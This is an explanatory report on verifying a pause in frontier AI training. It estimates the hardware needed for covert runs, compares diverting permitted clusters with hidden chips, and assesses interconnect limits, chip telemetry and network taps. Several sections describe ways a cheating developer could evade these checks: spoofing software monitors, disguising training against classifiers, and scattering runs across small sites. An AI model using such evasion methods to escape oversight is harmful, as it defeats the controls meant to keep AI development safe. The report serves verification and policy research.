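# Covert AI training during a pause: misusing permitted clusters or hiding undeclared chips

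## What a pause leaves running and the two ways to cheat

A pause on AI training is an agreed or imposed halt to training runs above a set size, during which AI chips may keep doing other work. Its proponents mainly fear that developers will build systems nobody can control, and they want time to prepare. Every serious proposal leaves some computing hardware switched on. Inspectors must establish that this hardware is not being used for forbidden training, and that no hardware at sites they don't know about is being used for it either.

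Modern AI models are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error and adjusting them to reduce it. Developers usually begin with pre-training on an enormous body of data, then use post-training to shape the model for particular tasks. Inference is the use of the finished model, when chips compute an answer without changing the weights. Training and inference consist largely of the same arithmetic and can run on the same chips, so a chip that stays on for inference could also be used for training.

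An AI chip is a processor specialized for that arithmetic, and a cluster is a group of chips connected so that they can share a job. The usual unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), define it as 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. Other sources compare chips in other formats, so their totals do not always match. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP it uses from start to finish. The time a run takes follows from simple division:

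time = size of run ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

Scher and colleagues calculate how long a training run would take on 16 H100s that compute in a faster 8-bit format and achieve half their top speed. A run of 10^22 FLOP would take 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times larger, would take two years.

### Why the limits fall on chips

A model's abilities depend on its data, the algorithms that train it and the amount of computation. Anyone with a copy of the data or algorithms can pass them on, but computation requires chips, which somebody has to make, ship and power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that inspectors can measure computing capacity, for example by operations per second, memory or the connections between devices, and that only a few companies have much of it. The supply chain is also narrow.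 According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them, and only ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they settle for limiting the computation that goes into them because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training.

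Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability and becomes less reliable over time. As algorithms have improved, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen to about a third each year. If that continued, the smallest cluster worth watching would shrink to a twenty-seventh of its original size after three years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on training methods as well, and to let a technical body lower the thresholds.

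### Three designs for a pause

As of December 2026, no government has put any of the designs below into force, and pause policy consists of proposals and voluntary steps by companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took one such step. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing smaller-scale research.

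The bluntest design would stop nearly all large-scale AI computing, whatever its purpose. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued for having the means to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical period. He would use this "soft pause" only if liability laws for AI harms proved too weak. Manufacturers would build a trusted security chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, which would run only while it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would serve every machine, so the three bodies could not let a favored user keep running while everyone else stopped. Buterin sees that as a safeguard against exemptions for armed forces.

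Consumer hardware stays outside the scheme. Industrial machines built before the security chips arrived presumably would too, unless their owners retrofitted them or a register of hardware covered them. During such a pause there would be hardly any permitted compute to misuse, and running an industrial machine at all would be a violation. A cheat would have to look for chips in the remaining 1 to 10 percent. Buterin calls the arrangement a temporary stopgap, reasoning that a job that needs a supercomputer today will probably fit on a laptop five years later.

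Scher and colleagues take the opposite approach and let most chips keep running. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents their November 2025 draft as one example of a possible agreement. The draft has the United States and China lead a coalition, and it sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about a week |
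| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

The 10^24 FLOP line is a little below the mid-2025 frontier. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the line and published the weights of many of them. A treaty can't recall published weights, but it can forbid large modifications to them, which is why the limit in the last row is stricter.

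The draft would also give governments 120 days to register all chip clusters and bring them into monitored facilities. A cluster is any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) that share a building, a fast network link or a common job. Large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because few individuals own that many chips, a banned training run on so few would be impractically slow, and smaller sets are very hard to find.

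During a pause, companies could keep serving existing versions of products such as ChatGPT, and factories could keep making chips, though the coalition might cap their output. Medium-sized training could continue under supervision. The technical body could even allow runs above 10^24 FLOP for uses it judged safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. If inspectors could not adequately check what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

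Scher and colleagues concede that, under this permissive approach, a country that openly broke the agreement would still have its chips, whereas destroying all chips and chip factories might set it back a decade or more. Their confidence in monitoring rests partly on an August 2025 judgment that inference on existing models could do little to bring superintelligence closer. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Scher and colleagues expected the checks to become harder the longer capabilities grew before an agreement.

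The newest of the three designs, from July 2026, permits more still. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a "Plan A" in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasting group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all into data centers, called "whitesites", that each side may audit. The planners think they could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would all have to register and accept inspections, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Software on the chips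 would eventually let either government halt their work at any time, which resembles Buterin's switch except that two rival states hold it.

Existing AI companies continue to train new models inside the whitesites, under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise in step until the mid-2030s and then hold at about the level of the most gifted humans. Plan A therefore limits the pace of AI progress for several years before pausing it, which makes an inspector's work harder. Under the MIRI draft, an inspector who finds a big training run in an ordinary inference cluster has found a violation, but in a whitesite the inspector must also find out which model the run will produce and how capable it will be. Physical signs that separate training from inference, such as heavy traffic between chips, are much less useful there.

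### Diversion and hidden chips

Anyone who wants to train a banned model during a pause needs chips, and can get them in two ways. The first is diversion, the secret use of permitted compute, which consists of declared chips still allowed to run for inference, science or other approved work. For example, an operator might report that a cluster is answering customers' questions while part of it trains a model. The second is to use hidden chips, which were never declared to inspectors because someone smuggled them, stockpiled them before the pause or made them in secret. Inspectors who suspect diversion know which building to visit and have to work out what its machines are doing, but they may not know that a building with hidden chips exists.

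The word "diversion" can mislead, because writers on export controls generally use it for smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips reached China in breach of American rules. Scher and colleagues also use "being diverted" for chips that leave the monitored supply chain. During a pause such chips would count as hidden, so figures on them are not evidence about the misuse of declared clusters.

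*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the problem in almost the same way from the verifier's side. To rule out undeclared computing, the verifier must confirm that the use of known AI data centers is accounted for, which guards against diversion. The verifier must also confirm that there are no hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used for violations.

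A cheat who diverts a cluster can leave the training run out of the records or enter it under a false description, such as a batch of inference. Accounting for the cluster's total use catches the omission but not the false entry, because the hours still add up. Baker and colleagues address false entries through a separate subgoal, which is to confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as the operator claims. An inspectorate that watches known clusters has to both account for their total use and verify what operators declare.

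Some chips don't fit neatly into either route. The MIRI draft doesn't require owners to declare sets of 16 H100s or fewer. These sets are lawful until someone links enough of them for a banned run. They then belong with the hidden chips, because they form the kind of scattered collection that Baker and colleagues want verifiers to rule out. Inspectors can also lose track of declared chips, for example when an operator writes them off as broken. Scher and colleagues would count every broken or surplus chip as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, and would require 14 days' notice and prior approval for any transfer.

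Baker and colleagues also consider only large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of chips for multiple months. On the assumptions behind the table above, 2,000 H100s would perform about 10^25 operations in two months, ten times the size at which the MIRI draft bans a training run. A verifier could therefore meet both subgoals for large-scale computing and still miss a run that the draft bans, whether in a declared cluster or a hidden one.

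## How much hardware each route needs

### Chips for one training run

Rearranging the formula for the length of a training run gives the number of chips that can finish it in a given time:

chips = size of run ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds available)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. It stays well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

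Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known in September 2026. At 40 percent utilization, an H100 running at its 16-bit speed (9.9 × 10^14 operations a second) performs about 6.2 × 10^21 operations in 180 days, so a run of that size needs about 81,000 H100s. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, needs about 160.

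OpenAI has since trained a larger model, GPT-6 Astra. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for it, which appears to be the highest published estimate for a 2026 model. By the formula, that would take about 160,000 H100-equivalents running for 180 days. OpenAI's disclosures about its hardware are consistent with this estimate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, on its first run with more than 100,000 GPUs. These were Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates at 2.53 H100-equivalents each. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 of them would finish 10^27 FLOP in just under four months.

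All these run sizes are rough estimates. Epoch AI regards even its "confident" estimates as accurate only to within a factor of three, and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of thirty. It also isn't always clear what to include. For example, Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data. A threefold error in run size would change the 81,000-chip figure to 27,000 or 240,000.

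The cheating developer's own choices matter about as much. An H100 works twice as fast in an 8-bit format, so a developer who could train that way at the same utilization would need about 41,000 chips. Training for longer reduces the number of chips even more. Long runs normally make little sense, because a shorter run that starts later, with better chips and methods, overtakes them. Epoch AI puts the economic limit on run length at about nine months. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates the limit as one divided by the combined growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, which gives about four and a half months in today's industry. Under the MIRI draft, which would slow all three, Rahman gets about two years (740 days).

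A pause therefore gives a cheat more time, so they need fewer chips. The run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs only about 20,000 H100s if it is spread over 740 days.

Better algorithms would further reduce the hardware needed. If they keep improving threefold a year, as they have recently, training a model as capable as Grok 4 would take 27,000 chips running for 180 days one year into the pause, and 9,000 after two years. Rahman assumes that the draft's restrictions on research would limit software progress to 50 percent a year, in which case it would take 54,000 chips after one year and 36,000 after two. Inspectors would therefore need to look for smaller operations over time than the 81,000 chips required at the start of the pause.

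### The stock those chips come from

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If a pause left all of them running for permitted work, the 81,000 chips in the example would be 0.4 percent of the permitted fleet. If computing power were instead cut by 99 percent, the upper end of Buterin's proposal, the equivalent of 200,000 H100s would remain, and 81,000 chips would be about 40 percent of the fleet.

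| Training run | H100-equivalents for 180 days | Share of a fleet of 20 million | Share of the 200,000 left by a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 160 | 0.0008% | 0.08% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 81,000 | 0.4% | 41% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 160,000 | 0.8% | 81% |

After such a cut, a run the size of Grok 4's would occupy 40 percent of the remaining chips for half a year, which an operator would probably struggle to explain. A 90 percent cut would leave two million chips, and the same run would need 4 percent of them. Neither cut would do much to hinder a covert run of 10^24 FLOP.

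Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the fleet's computing capacity had risen 2.6-fold in a year, and that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, had shipped TPUs equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If total sales grew at the same 2.6-fold rate, they would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The 81,000 chips would then be 0.16 percent of the fleet, and a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take 0.3 percent. Even a 99 percent cut would leave about 520,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three runs of that size at once.

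Training runs for frontier language models have also grown, by about fivefold a year over the long run according to Epoch AI. But by the estimates used here, the largest run only doubled in size between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. Whether the largest run's share of the world's chips rises or falls depends on which rate holds until a pause begins.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that manufacturers have delivered, including those never switched on and those since retired. It leaves out the smaller manufacturers, and most of its 90 percent intervals span about a factor of two. It defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed, while the worked example uses 16-bit speed. The shares still hold, because the ratio between two chips' speeds is usually about the same in either format.

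Of these caveats, the gap between delivery and operation matters most to an inspector. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If it takes six, about 12 million were. The other four to eight million were in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished halls. Even four million is about fifty times what the example run needs. If a pause began on an ordinary day, a similar number would be delivered but not yet running, and those chips would count as neither permitted nor hidden until someone declared them or failed to do so.

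The share of compute a covert run would take also depends on whose fleet it uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a run using 81,000 would take about 5 percent of its compute. Chinese companies together had roughly 1.16 million, according to New York Times reporting quoted in the chip-industry newsletter *Weekly*, so the same run would take 7 percent of theirs. Their total may be somewhat larger, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that about a tenth of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. Compute accounting can detect a missing 5 or 7 percent much more easily than a missing 0.4 percent, so inspectors should set their tolerances separately for each operator.

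They should also look beyond the best-known AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran smaller developers' models, advertising and recommendation systems, image and video generators, and work in biology and robotics. During a pause, firms that have never trained a frontier model would hold much of the permitted compute.

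### Three ways to count "less hardware"

An operator who diverts a permitted cluster already has the chips, building, power and staff, but a cheat who uses hidden chips has to acquire them. On Rahman's price assumptions, an H100 with its share of servers and networking costs about $50,000, so 81,000 of them would cost about $4 billion. The 160 chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $8 million, which a great many companies could afford.

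The hidden route needs fewer chip-hours. In the example, a secret but well-connected cluster could finish the run with 81,000 chips in 180 days, or about 350 million chip-hours. A diverted cluster is subject to whatever limits inspectors have placed on it. If those limits impose a slowdown factor of 10, the same run takes 3.5 billion chip-hours, and an operator who still wants to finish in 180 days must divert 810,000 chips. At a factor of 100, the operator must divert 8.1 million chips, about 40 percent of a fleet of 20 million. At a factor of 1,000, the run would take all 20 million chips two years.

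Finally, the routes differ in how much of the available stock they need. Without any slowdown, diversion uses only 0.4 percent of the permitted fleet, but the pool of hidden chips may be too small. Estimates of the hidden share under a strict agreement range from about 0.1 to 1.4 percent, or 20,000 to 280,000 chips out of a world stock of 20 million. A cheat who needs 81,000 chips would need about four times the smaller pool or 29 percent of the larger one, and several governments and companies might each own part of the pool. If the cheat can spend two years on the run, it needs only 20,000 chips, which just fits the smaller pool.

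Diverting permitted clusters costs less to start and can draw on far more chips, but each hidden chip does more training per hour. We can calculate how much inspectors would have to slow the permitted clusters before hidden chips became the better source of training.

### The break-even slowdown

Let *h* be the hidden share, and assume for now that hidden chips train at full speed. Let *d* be the fraction of declared chips that operators divert and *s* the slowdown factor on those chips. As fractions of what the world's whole stock could do without limits, the two routes yield:

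training on hidden chips = *h*

training on diverted chips = *d*(1 − *h*) ÷ *s*

They are equal when

*s* = *d*(1 − *h*) ÷ *h*

If operators diverted every declared chip (*d* = 1), the break-even slowdown would be about 1,000 for a hidden share of 0.1 percent and about 70 for a share of 1.4 percent. If they could divert only 5 percent without being noticed, those figures would fall to about 50 and 3.5, respectively.

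In the extreme case *d* = 1, every data center operator on Earth would have to stop serving customers and join in the cheating. Assuming this makes sense only if inspectors rely entirely on limits such as slow links between groups of chips and cannot otherwise see what the chips are doing. Compute accounting lowers *d* and interconnect limits raise *s*, but the result depends only on the ratio *d*/*s*. Cutting undetected diversion from 100 percent to 5 percent therefore has the same effect as making training twenty times slower, and it may disrupt legitimate users much less.

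Beyond the break-even point, stricter limits gain little because they do nothing to hidden chips. Total secret training is *h* + *d*(1 − *h*) ÷ *s*. At break-even this equals 2*h*, and with perfect limits it would still equal *h*. However much the inspectors spend on permitted clusters after that, they can remove at most half of what remains. In terms of a world stock of 20 million chips, with every declared chip diverted, the total is worth this many chips training at full speed:

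| Slowdown factor | Hidden share 0.1% | Hidden share 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,018,000 | 2,252,000 |
| 100 | 219,800 | 477,200 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 299,700 |
| 10,000 | 22,000 | 282,000 |

With a hidden share of 1.4 percent, tightening the limits from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 removes the equivalent of almost 1.8 million chips. Tightening them from 1,000 to 10,000 removes fewer than 18,000. Inspectors would remove more, 28,000, by finding a tenth of the hidden chips. At some point, tighter limits also interfere with ordinary inference.

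The formula covers the whole world, but an inspector usually worries about a particular suspect. Suppose the Chinese companies declared all of their 1.16 million H100-equivalents and diverted them all at once, and China also controlled every hidden chip in the world. The break-even slowdown would be 58 if 0.1 percent of 20 million chips were hidden, and 4 if 1.4 percent were. The less declared compute a suspect has relative to its possible hidden stock, the smaller the slowdown at which limits on its permitted clusters stop being worth tightening.

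At break-even, the two routes are equally productive, but both may still be productive enough to be dangerous. Even the optimistic figure for the hidden share, 0.1 percent, amounts to 20,000 chips, which could carry out more than 120 runs of 10^24 FLOP at the same time. If the hidden chips remain, no limit on permitted clusters can enforce a ban on runs of that size.

### What scattering costs

The assumption that hidden chips train at full speed is doubtful. It would hold for a secret data center with normal connections between its chips. But a cheat who fears that inspectors would spot such a building might split the chips among many small sites, which would have to work together over the internet.

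Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, wrote a simulator to estimate what that would take. It models a well-funded developer who has up to two years, keeps every site within the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and links the sites over consumer-grade internet, which is thousands of times slower than the connections inside a data center. Each site trains its copy of the model separately for a while, and then the sites exchange compressed updates and average them. Rahman simulates only pre-training, the phase that needs the most communication, reasoning that a developer who manages it will find the later phases easier.

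Scattering wastes computation in several ways. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes 2 to 10 percent in the runs Rahman models, and compressing the updates wastes about 1 percent. Averaging many copies usually causes the largest loss, between 10 and 85 percent of the useful work depending on the run. Overall efficiency falls from 80 percent for a run of 10^24 FLOP to 37 percent at 10^25 and 15 percent at the size of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B.

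Using small sites also lowers the model's quality. Each site has little memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model than is optimal for the amount of computation. An ordinary developer with a single cluster could get an equally good model with less computation.

| Simulated run, after efficiency losses | Sites | Hardware cost | Single-cluster run that gives an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
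| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

(The last figure in the row for the smallest target is above 10^24 because two sites overshoot that target.) Rahman considers the quality adjustment too harsh where the mismatch is modest, because developers often choose a smaller model to make inference cheaper. But the mismatch is large at 10^26 FLOP, where the cheat spends $3.8 billion on a model that a normal developer could match with about a fifth of the computation.

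Breaking a ban at 10^24 FLOP takes only two sites and $1.6 million, and inspectors have almost no chance of finding two rooms with 16 chips each. Their chances are better with frontier-scale runs. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, a single cluster costs about a third as much as scattered sites, and the gap widens for larger runs. On scattered sites, the run of 10^26 FLOP occupies about 75,000 H100-equivalents for two years. By the chip formula, one cluster working in 8-bit format at 40 percent utilization would need about 2,000 for the same period, so scattering multiplies the hardware almost forty times. Rahman's efficiency factor accounts for a multiple of about 2.5, and the rest is presumably due to chips sitting idle because of slow connections.

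The simulations did not cover a run the size of Grok 4's. If the number of sites rose only in proportion to the size of the run, a run that large would take more than 23,000 sites and about 375,000 H100-equivalents. Hiding 1.4 percent of the chip stock at the end of 2025 would not have supplied that many chips, but hiding the same share of a stock of 52 million H100-equivalents would supply about twice as many as needed.

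In the simulation, a connection ten times faster cuts the cost of the 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to $13 million, and one ten times slower raises it to $2.8 billion. Rahman sees no practical way to deny a determined cheat a decent internet connection, but inspectors do have some control over the links into and out of a declared cluster.

The claim that scattered training can cross the proposed thresholds seems mostly solid up to about 10^25 FLOP, but the site counts and costs near 10^26 are educated guesses. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the MIRI draft's limit, and did somewhat better than the simulator had predicted. But the main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion parameters, and Rahman extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies.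 With more cautious values for one of these factors, the quality-adjusted result at 2,000 sites falls by about half. Rahman also assumes, in the cheater's favor, that fresh training data is plentiful and all sites finish on time.

Rahman proposes counting memory as well as speed, because some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can stay within a limit on computing power and still hold a large model. Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. This would shrink the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. For equal quality, a cheater would need about five times as many sites, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50 percent more. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary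 of the same research, said the cost would nearly double and announced that the draft's definition of a cluster now includes the memory limit.

The extra sites probably matter more than the extra money, since each one needs equipment, a location and people who might reveal it. But the amendment works mainly in the middle of the range. The cheapest arrangements Rahman found for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already stay within the memory limit, so two small sites would still be enough to break the draft's basic ban.

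Scattering hidden chips slows them down, which raises the break-even slowdown that inspectors must impose on permitted clusters by the same factor. If every declared chip is diverted, the threefold penalty at 10^25 FLOP raises the break-even points from 1,000 and 70 to about 3,000 and 210. The almost fortyfold penalty at 10^26 FLOP raises them to about 38,000 and 2,700. Inspectors who drive hidden chips out of large buildings therefore make diversion the more productive route again, so strict limits on permitted clusters stay worthwhile for longer.

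## Checking that a permitted inference cluster is not training

Inspectors can slow covert training in a permitted inference cluster by restricting the traffic between groups of chips. They can also look for signs of training in the chips' physical behavior, in the data that enters and leaves the cluster, and in any gap between the cluster's capacity and its declared work. As of December 2026, these methods exist mostly as designs and small laboratory tests. Some could go into an existing data center within weeks, while others need equipment that nobody has built yet.

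### Interconnect limits

An interconnect limit caps the flow of data between groups of chips but not within a group, because a large model often spans dozens of chips. Groups that serve different customers hardly need to exchange data. In training, however, each group uses its own batch of examples to calculate how the weights should change, and the groups must combine these corrections, called gradients, before the next step.

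*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference in network traffic between training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. One set of its gradients takes up about 1.3 terabytes. If a training step lasts ten seconds, each group of chips has to send on the order of 100 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips that only runs inference needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, nearly a hundred thousand times less.

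Their test, published in July 2026 and supervised by MIRI, used two linked servers with two A100 chips each (an older Nvidia model than the H100). Traffic between the servers was 2 to 3 gigabytes a second during training and about 10 kilobytes a second while they answered text queries. They chose a limit of 1 megabyte a second. Image generation came closest to the limit, peaking at 700 kilobytes a second. Video generation used less bandwidth because each clip takes so long to compute.

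Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried low-communication training, in which two servers each train alone for 500 steps before exchanging updates. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still reached 150 to 200 megabytes a second and set off the alarm. This result is weaker than it looks because the test did not throttle the exchanges to stay under the limit. An operator who accepts slower exchanges can comply with a cap and still train, so the cap's value depends on how much it slows training.

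The Covenant-72B run, whose sites exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold, gives a rough estimate of how much a bandwidth limit would slow training. With the same compression, one update for a trillion-parameter model would be about 27 gigabytes. A rack limited to 10 megabytes a second would need about 46 minutes to send it, after only five minutes of computation (30 steps of ten seconds), so training would take about ten times as long. Ordinary training, which exchanges full gradients at every step, would take about 10,000 times as long.

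The estimated tenfold slowdown could be too low or too high. Covenant-72B had only 20 copies of the model, while a frontier cluster would need thousands, and averaging so many copies could waste much of the work. But a model a tenth the size would send a tenth as much data, and if its steps still took ten seconds, the slowdown would fall to about 2. Tightening the limit to 1 megabyte a second would raise the slowdown for the trillion-parameter model to roughly 90. Of these changes, only the tighter limit would bring the slowdown to the lower break-even value of about 70, which applies when operators can divert every declared chip.

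An interconnect limit also does not restrict training inside a group, and groups have become large. A rack of 72 Grace Blackwell chips, at 2.53 H100-equivalents each, has the capacity of about 180 H100s. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 160 H100s for 180 days, so a single rack could break the MIRI draft's basic ban without sending any data to another group. Eight racks in one group could complete about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the same time. Inspectors can insist on smaller groups, but each group must still be large enough to hold the model it serves. The limits are therefore mainly useful against runs far above the draft's threshold.

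Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that installing their monitor takes a couple of person-weeks and no new hardware. But the monitor runs on the operator's own computers, and they call this version "trivially spoofable". If the operator falsified the readings, inspectors would see only ordinary inference traffic. The monitor also took readings only every 15 seconds and did not cover every network port.

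Caps built into hardware would be harder to falsify. Baker and colleagues mention "fixed sets", small groups of chips whose connections make them impractical for large-scale training. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would remove the fast network between racks and limit the slower one that carries prompts and answers. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a proposal from the company Lucid Computing, combines a cap on each group of chips with a router that sends customers' requests to groups at random. The operator could then no longer choose which group receives which data, so it would be harder to split a training job among the groups.

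Honest operators will sometimes exceed the limit too, because loading a model onto a group of chips moves hundreds of gigabytes across the boundary. Inspectors could allow rare bursts, or require the weights to pass through a server they trust, which confirms that the model is approved. The server is harder to set up, but allowing bursts would also let in weights just trained elsewhere.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to slow

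Interconnect limits are based on how much chips need to communicate during pre-training. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so it runs at full speed under a limit designed to permit inference. Only adjusting the weights requires the heavy traffic that the limit obstructs.

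Suppose that generation makes up a share *g* of the computation and that the limit slows the rest by a factor *s*. The whole run then takes

*g* + (1 − *g*)*s*

times as long. In pre-training *g* is zero, so a limit with a slowdown factor of 10 makes the run ten times longer. If 95 percent of the work is generation, the same limit makes the run only 1.45 times longer, and a limit with a factor of 100 makes it about six times longer. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues along these lines that current prototypes for verifying inference would probably be ineffective, especially against reinforcement learning. The problem is worse if the operator also has hidden chips on which to make the adjustments.

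Inspectors can detect reinforcement learning by checking which model a cluster is running, even when the volume of traffic looks normal. After each update, the chips have to generate new attempts with the new weights, which are not on any list of approved models. Inspectors can also slow the updates by limiting how fast a rack receives data. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack needs about 28 hours to receive a trillion new weights in 8-bit format. Updates to a small part of the model would arrive much faster, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether interconnect limits would prevent that kind of training.

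### Chip telemetry

AI chips continuously measure their own power draw, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. These readings, called telemetry, can distinguish training from inference because training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as inference on it. The extra energy goes to calculating how the weights should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model forward. An operator can spread this energy use over a longer period or train less, but can't train without it.

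Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such measurements once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their 1,404 runs included training, inference and other work such as physics simulations and video rendering. A classifier trained on these records correctly identified 98.2 percent of cases as training or not. It missed 1.1 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the non-training work. When they left one chip model out of the records and tested the classifier on it, accuracy on undisguised work was still at least 99.4 percent.

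Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training jobs and improving the classifier in response. In the last round, the simulated cheat knew exactly how the previous classifier worked, and up to 94 percent of the disguised training got past it. Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier on some of these disguises and tested it on others it had not been trained on. It detected 43 to 87 percent of the training in that test, which their abstract reports as its accuracy for the hardest cases.

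They compare this situation to a developer having infiltrated the inspectorate and stolen its classifier. Excluding disguises that relied on such inside knowledge, the average detection rate for unfamiliar disguises was 95.2 percent. Once the classifier had trained on examples of a particular disguise, it caught every case of it. It also caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips at once, and a large banned run would have to use thousands. But the largest machines tested had only eight chips, so performance in a busy data center remains uncertain.

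Taking the readings does not measurably slow the chips, whereas a more detailed method of observing them adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to a job's running time. But an operator who controls the software could return false readings. Rahman and Tajdari make their results conditional on hardware that protects the counters, signs the readings and prevents changes to the monitoring program. They leave building that hardware to hardware engineers.

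False readings would look like normal ones, so inspectors need their own measurements to compare them with. Rahman and Tajdari checked one desktop computer's reported power draw against a meter at the wall socket. Inspectors could check racks in a similar way, but software can shape the power draw of a real training job, so a normal-looking power record does not prove that a cluster is running inference.

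*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which researchers recorded the electric current supplied to a chip during each declared type of work, then flagged later departures from those patterns. Across five runs, the method flagged 5 of 850 time windows, each the first window of its run, so something at startup probably caused the flags. The reference recordings have to be complete. When the researchers left out prefill, the stage at which a model processes a prompt, the method flagged all of it as undeclared. The method also could not fully distinguish declared inference from a hidden job running alongside inference on the same chip. An operator trying to conceal training would want that arrangement, so the method is not yet sufficient on its own.

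### Network taps and replay

To tell which model a cluster is running, inspectors need the data that goes in and out, because traffic volumes and power readings cannot show this. A network tap can copy the data from a cable, but no operator would hand a rival government its customers' messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) therefore proposes taps that send the inspectors only hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different code. The operator keeps the data and cannot alter it later without creating a mismatch with the hash.

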